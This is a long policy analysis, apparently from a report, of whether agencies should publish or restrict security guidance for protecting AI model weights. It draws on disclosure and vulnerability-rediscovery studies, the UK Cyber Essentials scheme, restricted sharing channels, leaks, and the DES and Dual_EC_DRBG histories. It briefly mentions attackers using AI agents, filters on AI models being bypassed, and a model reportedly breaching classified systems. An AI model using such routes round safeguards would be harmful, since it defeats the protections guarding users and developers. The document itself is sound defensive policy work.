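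These estimates are fragile. Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws during the study. Honeypots also catch mostly crude attacks, because a skilled spy has no reason to break into an empty computer. In Arora and colleagues' simpler comparison, published but unpatched flaws attracted more attacks than patched ones. The result reversed when they ran a regression that allowed for permanent differences between flaws, then changed back when they also allowed for the time since publication. Attacks increased after publication under every method.

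Some flaws attracted attacks while they were still secret, so at least a few attackers had found them without help. Publication also put pressure on the companies that could fix them. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study, co-written by two of them, which found that software companies released patches sooner when disclosure came early. Companies also moved faster when the flaw was announced by CERT/CC, an established organisation that issues public warnings. A public government warning about a chip or cloud service used in AI training might similarly push its maker to release a fix sooner, while a warning to the maker's customers under a confidentiality agreement might not.

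In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) studied records from 11 million real computers instead of honeypots. The computers ran security software made by Symantec, where both researchers worked. They searched for zero-day attacks, which exploit a flaw before it is publicly disclosed, by looking for malicious files that had reached the computers before disclosure. They found 18 flaws, disclosed between 2008 and 2011, that attackers had exploited in this way. Eleven of these were not previously known to have been used in zero-day attacks.

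Attackers had been using the 18 flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and one of them for 30 months. They had used 15 of the flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million machines. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

The larger number, which appeals to supporters of secrecy, does not compare like with like. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure, when antivirus software was not detecting them, and antivirus detections afterwards. Their method also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's own analysts had listed for those years, partly because some attacks were aimed at very few organisations. If it also missed early attacks on the 18 flaws, the true increase was smaller.

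Disclosure still very likely led to many more attacks, but for AI it matters who made them. Before disclosure, a small number of attackers had a method that almost nobody could detect. Disclosure gave the method to many more attackers, but it also meant that security software could recognise it and a patch could stop it. If the small group is a foreign intelligence service seeking model weights, disclosure deprives the most dangerous attacker of an effective method and gives everyone else a less effective version. A developer that installs patches within days would usually benefit, but one that takes a year might not.

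### Full disclosure compared with a head start

An agency can share security information with a limited group before making it public. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a 2015 study by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, compared full disclosure with limited disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software company or security firms first and the public later. According to their article for the LSE, they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. Course notes from Temple University date the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

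Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more firms than limited disclosure did. It also made them end sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same under both. Ransbotham and Mitra infer that full disclosure led defenders to act faster, since attackers give up on a flaw when they can no longer exploit it. They don't conclude that limited disclosure is better.

The effect of full disclosure was larger in periods when people reported many flaws at once. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* suggests that attackers may choose busy periods, when security staff have to divide their attention. An agency could therefore do some good by saving non-urgent warnings for quiet weeks.

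The study is good evidence about a head start of weeks or months, but much weaker evidence about permanent secrecy, because limited disclosure also ended in publication. It also averages across 960 ordinary firms. For a frontier developer, the timing of attacks may matter much more than the total number. A developer that can fix a flaw in two weeks would be safe from attacks that start in the third week, but not from the same number of attacks starting immediately.

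### More attacks can mean fewer successes

These studies count attempts, whereas attacker gain is about the chance of success. The two can move in opposite directions, as a simple model by Arora and colleagues shows. If attackers make *k* attacks on random computers, a share *n* of computers contains the flaw, and a share *θ* of their owners has fixed it, then the expected number of successful attacks is

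*k* × *n* × (1 − *θ*).

Publication increases the number of attacks, because more attackers know about the flaw and can get tools to exploit it. It also leads more owners to install the patch. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all computers have the flaw and nobody has fixed it, so 500 of 1,000 attacks succeed. Publication then triples the number of attacks to 3,000. If 90% of the owners of affected computers install the patch, only 150 attacks succeed. If half of them do, 750 succeed, which is more than before publication. In this example, publication reduces the number of successful attacks only if more than two thirds of these owners install the patch.

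Offsetting a larger increase in attacks requires patching many more computers. If attacks rise a hundredfold, 99% of owners must install the patch to keep successful attacks from rising. If attacks rise 100,000-fold, almost every owner must install it. Bilge and Dumitras's figures would therefore be alarming for ordinary computer users even if the true increase were a small fraction of what they reported.

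The model fits criminals, who attack computers more or less at random and take any they can get into. A spy who wants the weights of one AI model makes a few careful attempts on one company. For that company, *θ* is either 0 or 1 when the spy attacks, and the number of others who have installed the patch doesn't matter unless some of them are its suppliers.

### How long a secret lasts

If an agency keeps quiet about a weakness, attackers may still find it. In Shapiro and Siegel's model, the case for secrecy depends on how likely this is. Two studies from 2017 estimated a closely related probability for software and got quite different answers.

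For the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied a private collection of flaws that their owners had kept secret, which held more than 200 (*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, 2017). According to CyberScoop, other people had found and made public only 40% of these flaws after 14 years, the longest period Ablon and Bogart could examine.

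*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used public and company records of more than 2,600 serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox web browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%. The table compares the rates over time.

| Time since first discovery or report | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues, Chrome | Herr and colleagues, Android |
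|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.9% | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| 1 year | 5.7% | 10.2% | 21.9% |

At three months, the Android rate is more than 20 times RAND's. Much of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. RAND compared a private collection with public knowledge, so it could not count flaws that someone else, such as a foreign intelligence service, had also found but kept secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's presentation of the same research, says that comparing several private collections would have been ideal. Herr and colleagues counted flaws found by any two parties, including a company's own staff and an outsider.

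The Harvard and RAND datasets also contained different kinds of flaws. The Harvard data consisted of flaws that people had found and reported, often in popular software whose makers paid rewards for such reports, so many people were searching in the same places. RAND's flaws belonged to people who wanted to keep using them and presumably preferred flaws that others would struggle to find. Figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, offer some support for this. Its researchers rediscovered 16.9% of the most severe flaws but 28.1% of those one level down.

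The Harvard figures could be too high for some reasons and too low for others. Herr and colleagues first published higher rates for the two browsers, then cut each by about three percentage points after finding that some apparent rediscoveries were automatic reports from Google's own testing system or repeat reports by the same person. Some of the remaining pairs may not have been independent either, because researchers watch where their rivals succeed. But the records also miss some rediscoveries, because people have little reason to report a flaw after a patch comes out, and some people who find a flaw never report it. Heartbleed, a famous flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for years until two groups found it within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

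RAND's sample is probably the closer match for secrets held by an intelligence agency, although its rediscovery rate is too low because it leaves out rediscoveries that were kept quiet. Herr and colleagues decline to apply their rates to such secrets, since nobody outside the government knows how its flaws differ from others. The first version of their paper did apply them to the NSA as a thought experiment, but they later removed it. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint presentation by the two teams (Herr, Ablon and colleagues), explains how people could use RAND's results to argue either for keeping flaws or for disclosing them.

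Even low rediscovery rates add up when an agency keeps many weaknesses secret. The list that Section 6601 asks for could be long. If ten weaknesses each had a 5.7% chance of rediscovery within a year, and the chances were independent, there would be a 44% chance that somebody would find at least one. At 12.7% each, the chance would be 74%. An attacker who finds one weakness doesn't learn the other nine, but one may be enough to get in. An agency therefore can't assume that its list will stay useful only to defenders just because each item is obscure.

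An agency can also have its whole list of secret flaws stolen at once. A group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and WannaCry, a worm that spread in 2017, used one of the flaws those tools exploited. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found one of the five serious flaws in the leak, a rediscovery rate of 20%, but they warn against reading much into such a small and unrepresentative sample. Rediscovery rates also understate the risk of keeping a flaw secret, because they don't include theft.

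### What attackers do when a secret is about to expire

Attackers may behave differently if they expect a flaw to be disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras give two examples. In 2004 somebody released the Witty worm less than 48 hours after the flaw it exploited was disclosed, and some people suspected that its author had held it back until a patch was about to appear. In 2011 the attackers who broke into the security company RSA sent the same malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it exploited became public, apparently to get as much use from it as they could.

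Two anecdotes don't establish a pattern, but the reasoning is sound. Attackers have reason to save a secret method for a good target only if they expect it to keep working. If an agency announces that it will publish a weakness in three months, an attacker who already knows about it has a reason to use it now. Expiry dates for withheld passages are still a good idea, but the agency might do better to share them only with the companies that have to fix the weakness.

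None of the studies above measured whether state hackers change their methods after a public threat intelligence report describes them. It probably depends on what the report reveals. Hackers can rent new servers in a day, but replacing a program that took months to write is more of a setback, and a bribed administrator may be irreplaceable. Hackers can also infer from what a report omits which of their tools investigators seem not to have noticed. So an agency that publishes server addresses may protect everyone for a few days but lose its ability to watch those servers. It would make more sense to publish the general method, which is harder for hackers to abandon and more useful to developers designing defences.

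### How AI changes the old numbers

These measurements all use data from 2017 or earlier, before AI models could hack real organisations by themselves, as several did in 2026.

The figures for the delay between disclosure and attack are probably the most out of date. Arora and colleagues measured average delays of 16 and 40 days. Bilge and Dumitras found that attackers exploited 42% of the flaws in their wider sample within 30 days of disclosure, so most defenders had at least a month. RAND put the median time to turn a newly found flaw into a working attack at 22 days, according to *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*. These figures reflect how long skilled people needed to study a flaw and write code. Researchers had shown by 2008 that a program could sometimes produce an attack automatically from a patch, and current AI models can do far more of this work.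 The evidence that defenders have two weeks to install a patch is more than 20 years old.

AI probably makes rediscovery more common too, because it lets many more people search the same software. Google's automatic testing system is a small, early example. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when both this system and an outsider found it, reasoning that a widely available tool makes malicious users more likely to find the same flaws. People who give the same AI model the same task may well get the same answer. Two AI companies' independent discoveries in cryptography suggest that rediscovery isn't limited to software flaws. RAND's rediscovery rate of under 1% in three months therefore looks especially doubtful as a guide to 2026.

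If so, a private head start is riskier than it used to be. If an agency gives developers 90 days to repair a weakness before publishing, RAND's old rate implies a less than 1% chance that somebody else will publicly reveal the weakness in that time. The Android rate implies a 20% chance that somebody else will report it, and AI could push that figure higher. But publishing without a head start is also riskier if attackers need hours instead of weeks to exploit a weakness. A shorter head start is the sensible response to both changes, at least for software that developers can patch quickly.

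Mitra and Ransbotham's finding about busy periods may become more important. If AI tools report flaws faster than security staff can handle them, every week will be busy. Publication will then help attackers more than it did in 2006, unless AI speeds up patching just as much.

How much published security information helps attackers depends on which of them have good models. Lohn distinguishes between AI whose developers control access, AI they can control only to a limited extent, and AI that has spread freely. If developers tightly control access, they could use the best models to find and fix flaws before criminals have anything similar. They lose that advantage once capable models are freely available. Lohn calls his individual judgements preliminary.

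AI has less effect on some of the older findings. It can help a thief write a convincing message to a storage administrator, but it doesn't make the administrator easier to meet in person. RAND's work on maps is an intermediate case, because AI can combine public sources but can't extract a building's alarm settings from documents that don't contain them.

### Where AI guidance fits

A flaw in a named program is unusually useful to an attacker because every copy of the program has it. An attacker can practise on one copy and then use the method on thousands of other people's computers, which is why attacks rise so sharply after disclosure. Attacks can fall again for the same reason, since one patch repairs every copy that receives it.

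General advice, such as "limit who can copy the weights", has none of these features. It doesn't identify a target or a method, and it gives attackers nothing to practise on. No study has counted the attacks that followed the publication of such advice, and it would be hard to know which attacks to count. The closest evidence is RAND's study of maps, which found that even the most sensitive-looking public documents rarely gave attackers anything they needed. An agency can reasonably assume that attackers gain almost nothing when it publishes ordinary security recommendations.

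Some AI guidance lies between these extremes. Honeypot evidence suggests that attackers could still use the patched flaw in the NSA's Model Context Protocol sheet against people who haven't installed the patch, but the sheet probably added little to that risk because the flaw was already in a public catalogue. Most of the sheet is about weaknesses in how the protocol works, such as optional authorisation. Attackers can practise exploiting these on their own systems, as they can with a software flaw, but no single patch will remove them because each organisation has to configure its own system. Attacks on such weaknesses might therefore decline more slowly than the software studies would predict.

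The invented warning about backups is harder to classify. It doesn't name a product, and an outsider can't use it until they have found a way into the company, so for them it is closer to general advice. For a dishonest employee who already has access to the backups, it is more like a published flaw with instructions for exploiting it. A study that counted attacks from the internet would miss that employee, so the software evidence can't show that the warning is safe to publish.

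Defences built into AI models, such as filters that block dangerous requests, are more like software, because researchers who know how one works can often design an attack that gets round it.

Flaws in widely used hardware are probably the worst case. A serious flaw in one of ASPEED's server-management chips would be present in many data centres, and a foreign intelligence service could buy the chip and study it for as long as it liked. If a software update could fix the flaw, attacks might rise sharply and then decline, as they usually do. If the only remedy were a new chip, attacks could continue for years, and a public description could do more damage than even the largest increases that Bilge and Dumitras found would indicate.

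## Do defenders act on public or restricted guidance?

Security guidance, whether public or restricted, helps only if defenders act on it. Researchers have studied fairly often whether organizations follow public guidance, though mostly among ordinary businesses. Restricted guidance is much harder to assess because recipients can't discuss what they received, and much of the evidence comes from auditors, whose job is to look for faults.

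### What the UK's basic controls can stop

Some of the best evidence on public guidance comes from Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that dates from 2014. The scheme began after CESG, a government security agency, investigated attacks on several large organisations. According to CESG's successor, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the attackers were capable but their techniques were "not cutting-edge". One or more of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The controls are firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. The government published the controls, but its account of the investigation doesn't name the victims, so the scheme is an early example of split release.

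Anyone can read the requirements, and an organisation can pay for a certificate that it renews every year. For the basic certificate, an outside body verifies the organisation's self-assessment. A higher level adds independent testing.

Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015) at Lancaster University assessed the controls in *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*. They picked 200 flaws at random from public lists for 2013 and 2014, studied the networks of four small firms, and judged whether the controls would stop an attacker from exploiting each flaw. They didn't attack the networks, because small firms can't easily separate a test system from the one they work on. The right-hand column comes from a later journal version, *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues.

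| Effect of the five controls | All 200 flaws | The 137 flaws that applied to at least one firm |
|---|---|---|
| Full protection | 131 | 95 |
| Partial protection | 61 | 40 |
| No protection | 8 | 2 |

The British government often quotes a figure of 99% from this work. It appears, for example, in the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which consultants wrote for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. But the 99% includes partial protection. The controls fully protected the firms against only 69% of the flaws that applied to them. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm stayed exposed until the product's maker released a patch.

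Such and colleagues also assumed that firms would follow the requirements almost perfectly. They left out insiders, deception of staff and targeted attacks, which are the main methods a foreign intelligence service would use against an AI developer.

In a later study, *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) examined confidential reports on 45 real breaches, obtained from a company that manages other organisations' security. They drew each breach as a tree of causes and marked where a control would have blocked the attacker. The five Cyber Essentials controls would have stopped most of the attacks at the first stage. Once an intruder was inside, organisations often needed other measures too, such as monitoring and backups.

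This method probably overstates how effective the controls are. Once you know how an attack went, it is easy to find the step that would have stopped it, but the intruder might then have tried another way in. A criminal with thousands of possible victims would often give up instead, but a state that wants one company's model weights would keep trying.

### Few businesses read the advice

In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), only 17% of British businesses recognised the name Cyber Essentials when an interviewer mentioned it, but 24% reported having controls in all five areas the scheme covers. At least 7% of businesses therefore reported having the controls without knowing of the scheme. Counting every business whose practices match a piece of advice overstates how many acted on it, because many would have done the same thing anyway.

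Guidance can also reach people who don't know where it came from. Only 1% of businesses named the NCSC as a source of advice, while 27% named outside consultants or IT providers. Some of those consultants have presumably read the NCSC's guidance, and they couldn't pass it on so freely if it were restricted.

DSIT surveyed 516 organisations that had never held a certificate and found that 13% had used the scheme's published guidance to improve their security. This is unusually direct evidence of what publication adds, since these organisations were not on any list of participants. The 13% is probably too high nationally, because few businesses know the scheme, but even a much smaller share would mean more organisations using the guidance than holding certificates. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* put the number of certificate holders at just over 31,000 in February 2024, out of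 more than five million eligible organisations.

People also overstate their own compliance. In the 2025/2026 survey, 5% of businesses said they held a certificate. That would be about 70,000 businesses by the survey's estimate of how many there are, more than twice the number of organisations of all kinds that held one in early 2024. The scheme has grown since then, but perhaps not by that much. Computer Weekly reports that in another government survey, the share of businesses claiming to adhere to the scheme rose from 23% to 30% in a year. Part of that rise may be a change in what people say rather than in what they do.

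In 2023 about 31% of large British businesses held a certificate, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. Frontier developers have security teams whose job includes reading this kind of advice, so their uptake should be well above the national average. Many of their suppliers are small firms that may never see the advice. Publishing it lets an agency reach these firms, but somebody probably still has to point them to it.

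### The insurance figures

DSIT cites 2022 data showing that organisations with Cyber Essentials certification made 80% fewer cyber insurance claims than uncertified organisations with the same policy. In 2024 the cybersecurity minister quoted a newer figure of 92% and concluded that "Cyber Essentials is working", according to The Record.

Neither figure shows how much the scheme reduces losses, because careful organisations are more likely to get a certificate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of careful organisations and 5% of careless ones make a claim each year, and that the certificate has no effect on either. If all the careful organisations and none of the careless ones get certificates, certified organisations will make 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones. This selection effect probably doesn't explain all of the real difference, since the controls do block common attacks,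 but nobody has published an estimate of how much it explains.

DSIT's consultants didn't measure attacks either, partly because many organisations never suffer a serious one and those that do may not disclose it. They surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and compared them with 516 others. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident the controls protected them against common threats. But the holders also thought it highly likely they would have adopted the controls without the certificate, and the comparison group was about as confident in its own security.

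A before-and-after study would be better evidence. The consultants considered following organisations from before they got a certificate until at least a year later, but chose the comparison because it was quicker. An insurer could get even stronger evidence by offering free certification to a random half of its customers and comparing their claims with those of the other half.

### Orders and contracts move more people than advice

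DSIT asked certificate holders why they had first joined the scheme, and the most common main reason, given by 35%, was that government contracts required it. A third of all the contracts they had signed in the past year required a certificate, so anyone who wanted those contracts had to act on the text, which was the same for everyone.

American policy allows a cleaner comparison. CISA publishes a list of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. Since November 2021, a binding directive has required civilian federal agencies to fix listed flaws by set deadlines, while CISA can only urge everyone else to do so. Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security by scanning their systems from outside, reported in 2024 that the median time to fix a flaw was 174 days if it was listed and 621 if it was not. Federal agencies were more likely than other organisations to meet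 CISA's deadlines.

The list accounts for only part of the difference between 174 and 621 days. Flaws that attackers are already using tend to be serious and get plenty of publicity, so many organisations would have fixed them sooner anyway. Even 174 days is a long time when attackers may need only hours. The list also names a specific product and repair, which makes it much easier to act on than general advice about protecting model weights.

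Government bodies don't always follow security guidance, even when ordered to. Australia's signals intelligence agency publishes eight security measures, called the Essential Eight. The agency estimated that four of them would stop at least 85% of the targeted intrusions it dealt with. Like the British studies, this is a judgement in hindsight, not a measured fall in attacks. Since 2022, Australia has required most of its central government bodies to reach the second of three maturity levels in all eight areas. Only 25% reported doing so in 2023, and 15% in 2024, after the agency made the requirements harder.

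In the earlier calculation with ten AI developers, publication cut expected thefts from 1.6 to 1.3 a year. If a binding rule got nine of the ten to adopt the measure, expected thefts would fall to 1.1. Making a measure compulsory may therefore matter more than who can read about it. A government can't fairly enforce a rule on companies that haven't seen it, though. It could show a restricted rule to a few frontier developers, as nuclear regulators do with plant operators, but a rule for a long supply chain would probably have to be public.

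Companies can also impose rules on their suppliers. Of the certificate holders DSIT surveyed, 15% required their suppliers to have a certificate and another 33% were considering it. An AI developer could similarly require its suppliers to meet a public standard, which they could do without a clearance or an introduction to the NSA.

### Good practice and AI-assisted attacks

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (November 2026) discussed a recent wave of attacks by AI agents. Criminals and others were combining software designed for authorised security testing with cheap AI models. These tools work quickly, adjust after failed attempts and can run continuously. Even so, none of the weaknesses involved were new, and the agency said that "nearly everything" it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing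 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

This is good evidence that the old public advice is still worth following. It also suggests that many organisations had not followed it, since the attacks exploited weaknesses the NCSC had been warning about for years.

The NCSC's sample provides little evidence about whether good practice would stop a determined state from stealing model weights. The NCSC could only describe attacks that somebody had noticed, and the tools these attackers used are easy to detect. An intelligence service that spent two years getting one employee into a company's storage team would not show up in the same data. The tools also search for common mistakes, such as a forgotten access key. A developer that had corrected all of these would be safe from most of the attackers in the sample, but would still be exposed to bribery, tampered hardware and unpublished flaws.

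According to Martin, the FBI has warned that state-sponsored groups, not only criminals, use Artex, the most prominent of these tools. States often take an easy route if a company leaves one open, so basic precautions at least force them to use methods that are more expensive and more likely to fail.

The finding may also soon be out of date. The NCSC warned that future tools might be stealthier, and a week later it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The title suggests that the NCSC had become less confident that familiar precautions would be enough.

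### What AI developers have adopted

Frontier developers have adopted some published advice, most visibly RAND's security levels. Google's Gemini 2.5 model card was an early example. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework goes further by recommending a RAND level for each dangerous capability a model might reach. Google DeepMind adds that one company's precautions will do much less good if the rest of the industry doesn't adopt them.

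Anthropic adopted stricter protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It said these included more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to model weights and limiting how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. RAND had recommended both measures a year earlier.

Anthropic may not have acted because of RAND's report. It had publicly recommended two-person control in July 2023, before the report was published, and the experts RAND interviewed included staff of frontier companies. Some of the advice may have started in the companies, gone into the report, and come back to them. Even then, publication could have helped a security team persuade its managers, or given smaller companies something to copy, but nobody has measured whether it had these effects.

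The companies also admit to gaps. Anthropic said in 2025 that its new protections were not meant to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as well-resourced states and insiders working for them. The outside assessments also suggest gaps, since they either put frontier companies at about SL3 or conclude that nobody can tell. Companies have adopted the cheaper measures in the public advice and are far behind on the rest. The likely obstacles are cost, inconvenience and hardware that doesn't exist yet, and a secret version of the same advice would not remove any of them.

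Organisations that use other people's models are probably further behind. In DSIT's 2025/2026 survey, 31% of British businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Only 24% of these had any security practices to manage AI risks. The NSA and its partners wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for organisations like these, and there are far too many of them to brief in person.

### Who gets restricted information, and how fast

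Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free CISA service through which companies and agencies exchange signs of attack, such as the address of a server that hackers are using. Participants have to sign up, and their computers then exchange the data in near real time. Published documents are slower because someone has to write and approve them, and people may not read them.

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported in 2024 that the number of participants in the service had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022. The number of indicators shared had fallen by 93%, mainly because one federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns. A restricted channel can therefore depend heavily on one or two contributors, and outsiders may not notice when they leave.

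AIS is weak evidence about restricted guidance because the server addresses it shares are useful for a few days and computers can block them automatically. People have to read advice on protecting model weights, debate it and spend money to act on it. Keeping contributors is probably a problem for both.

The law also affects participation. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share indicators with the government or each other. Congress let it expire on 30 September 2025, then revived it that November for only a short period. A company's lawyers may hesitate to approve a permanent sharing arrangement when this protection could lapse again.

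Classified channels are slower than public ones and reach fewer people. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the obstacles agencies saw to warning operators of critical infrastructure included limits on sharing classified information and the difficulty of getting security clearances for company employees. If officials classify a document more highly than necessary, they have to wait for a clearance or rewrite the document before they can warn the engineer who needs it.

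Restricted warnings can also be hard to use. Such and colleagues studied a British partnership whose members exchanged information about threats. They recommended that more organisations join, but found that small firms would struggle with its technical language. Some warnings described an attack without explaining the underlying problem, so only readers with inside knowledge could understand them. A frontier developer's security team would cope better with these warnings than a small firm, but it may know no more than that firm about a foreign intelligence service's methods.

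### Private work with AI companies

The NSA's December statement about its work with AI companies, reported by Lotz among others, gives no examples of an attack that this work prevented or a precaution that a company adopted because of it. The NSA would have good reasons to keep its successes quiet, so the lack of examples isn't evidence of failure. But without them, outsiders can't compare the NSA's briefings with its publications, even roughly.

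The NSA made the statement during a dispute about whether it was holding back research. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, describes rules the agency was reportedly considering. One would require security clearances for sensitive AI work on cryptography, and another would give the NSA a first look at important code-breaking findings. The agency denied that it was "slowing down advances in technology". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research.

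If the reports are right, they also matter for whether defenders act on guidance. A company might tell the NSA less about its weaknesses if it thinks the conversation could lead to limits on its research. But it might also take the agency's advice more seriously for the same reason. With an adviser that had no say over its work, the company might be more open but less inclined to follow the advice.

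AI companies also share information without the government. *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* (Urwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have exchanged details of distillation attacks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group they founded with Microsoft. They evidently trust each other enough to do this even though they compete. Five months later, the NSA, CISA and the FBI published their own advisory on distillation, perhaps because cloud providers and smaller developers also needed the information.

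Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a better example of what a restricted channel can achieve. Anthropic gave access to its Mythos model to about 200 partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, before it was willing to release the model publicly. The company says Mythos found thousands of software flaws, one of them 27 years old (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*).

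Glasswing partners that make widely used software can fix a flaw and send the repair to millions of people. Restriction works well here because a few recipients can act for everyone else. It works less well for a measure like two-person control, which every company has to put in place for itself. Glasswing also gave its partners a tool, and they may have been more eager to use it than to read a document.

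### Allies shut out

On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to limit its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to US citizens, after somebody found a way round their safeguards. Paganini reports that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everybody. The order also cut off users in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, America's closest intelligence partners. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access while it was evaluating the two models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

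This restriction applied to models and lasted less than three weeks, but a restriction on guidance could exclude the same people. All four countries' cybersecurity agencies helped write *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, and the staff who worked on it could not read a document restricted to US citizens. An agency can avoid this by naming the allies who may receive a document, as American officials routinely do with intelligence.

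The harder problem is that frontier developers employ many researchers and engineers who aren't American, and some of them work on the systems that need protecting. If a warning were restricted to US citizens, a security chief would have to tell these colleagues to change something without telling them why.

### Leaks from restricted channels

Restricted documents sometimes reach attackers. Microsoft gives selected security companies early details of flaws in its products so they can prepare defences. In 2012 it expelled one of them, the Chinese company Hangzhou DPTech, for leaking such details. In 2022 a hacker joined InfraGard, an FBI network for people who protect critical infrastructure, by applying in the name of a company's chief executive, and then offered the contact details of more than 80,000 members for sale. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Air National Guard with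 a Top Secret clearance, was arrested over classified documents that had appeared in an online chat group.

The three cases have little in common technically. In Microsoft's case the recipient broke its agreement, the FBI admitted an impostor, and the Air National Guard trusted someone it had investigated. Even the strictest vetting doesn't rule out leaks like these.

Attackers can also break into the systems where an agency stores its documents. In November 2026 Nextgov reported that hackers had got into an unclassified system belonging to the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Classified systems may not be much safer. Senator Mark Warner said in June that the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Paganini cautions that this account is second-hand and unconfirmed. If it is even roughly true, an agency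 can't assume that a classified network will keep a list of AI companies' weaknesses secret.

Nobody knows what share of restricted documents leak. Journalists report leaks but not the documents that stay secret, so a list of famous leaks makes restriction look worse than it is. Agencies also don't always find out when a document has leaked.

Even a moderate risk of leaks considerably strengthens the case for publication. The earlier calculation assumed no leaks, and publication was better unless it raised attackers' chance of success by more than about 23%. If a restricted text has a 50% chance of reaching attackers immediately, restriction prevents only half of the harm that publication would do, while developers who weren't on the list still don't get the advice. The break-even point then rises from about 23% to 60%. If the chance of a leak is above about 81%, publication is better however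 much the text would help attackers.

These figures apply to a single document sent to everyone on the list. An agency can lower the risk by giving each company only the passages about its own systems, so that one leak doesn't expose the other companies. Deleting restricted material once companies have made the repair would also help, because hackers could no longer steal it.

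## Secret reasons and secret standards: can outsiders trust them?

When an agency publishes advice and withholds the reasons, readers have to decide how far to trust the agency. This is unusually hard with the NSA, which protects the US government's codes and breaks other people's. It has twice helped write a public encryption standard with parts that nobody explained. The hidden reasons were partly good in one case and very probably bad in the other.

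### Two standards with unexplained parts

In the 1970s, IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) for the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, with advice from the NSA. The government adopted it in 1977 to protect unclassified data. The whole algorithm was public, including eight tables of numbers at its core, but IBM and the NSA would not explain how they had chosen the numbers. The key was also short, at 56 bits, whereas a version of the IBM cipher from which DES descended had a 128-bit key.

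Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could find a DES key in about a day by trying every possibility. Other critics suspected that the cipher's tables hid a shortcut known only to the NSA. The Senate intelligence committee investigated and reported in 1978 that the NSA had not tampered with the design, though it had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough. The committee published only a summary, so critics had to trust the committee as well as the NSA.

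The explanation for the tables emerged in the 1990s. The cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a general method for attacking ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, then revealed that IBM had known about the method since 1974 and had chosen the tables to withstand it. After discussions with the NSA, IBM had kept its reasons secret because they would have exposed a method that worked against many other ciphers. A declassified NSA history confirms that the agency helped strengthen the tables, but also records that it wanted a key of only 48 bits and settled for 56.

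Each bit removed from a key halves the work of trying every possibility, so a 56-bit key is 256 times easier to find than a 64-bit one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. The critics had been right about the key, which they could judge because its length was public and the arithmetic was simple, but wrong about the tables, which they couldn't judge without knowing the secret method.

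Dual_EC_DRBG was an algorithm that generated random numbers for making encryption keys. NIST published it in 2006 in a standard that the NSA had helped write. It relied on two constants whose origin NIST did not explain. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a matching secret number and used it to predict the algorithm's output. They did not accuse anyone of doing so, and the algorithm stayed in the standard.

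In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to put weaknesses into encryption standards, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. That month, NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and it later withdrew it. The NSA has not publicly admitted to a back door, but Michael Wertheimer, who ran the agency's research directorate, wrote in 2015 that its continued support for the generator after Shumow and Ferguson's discovery was regrettable.

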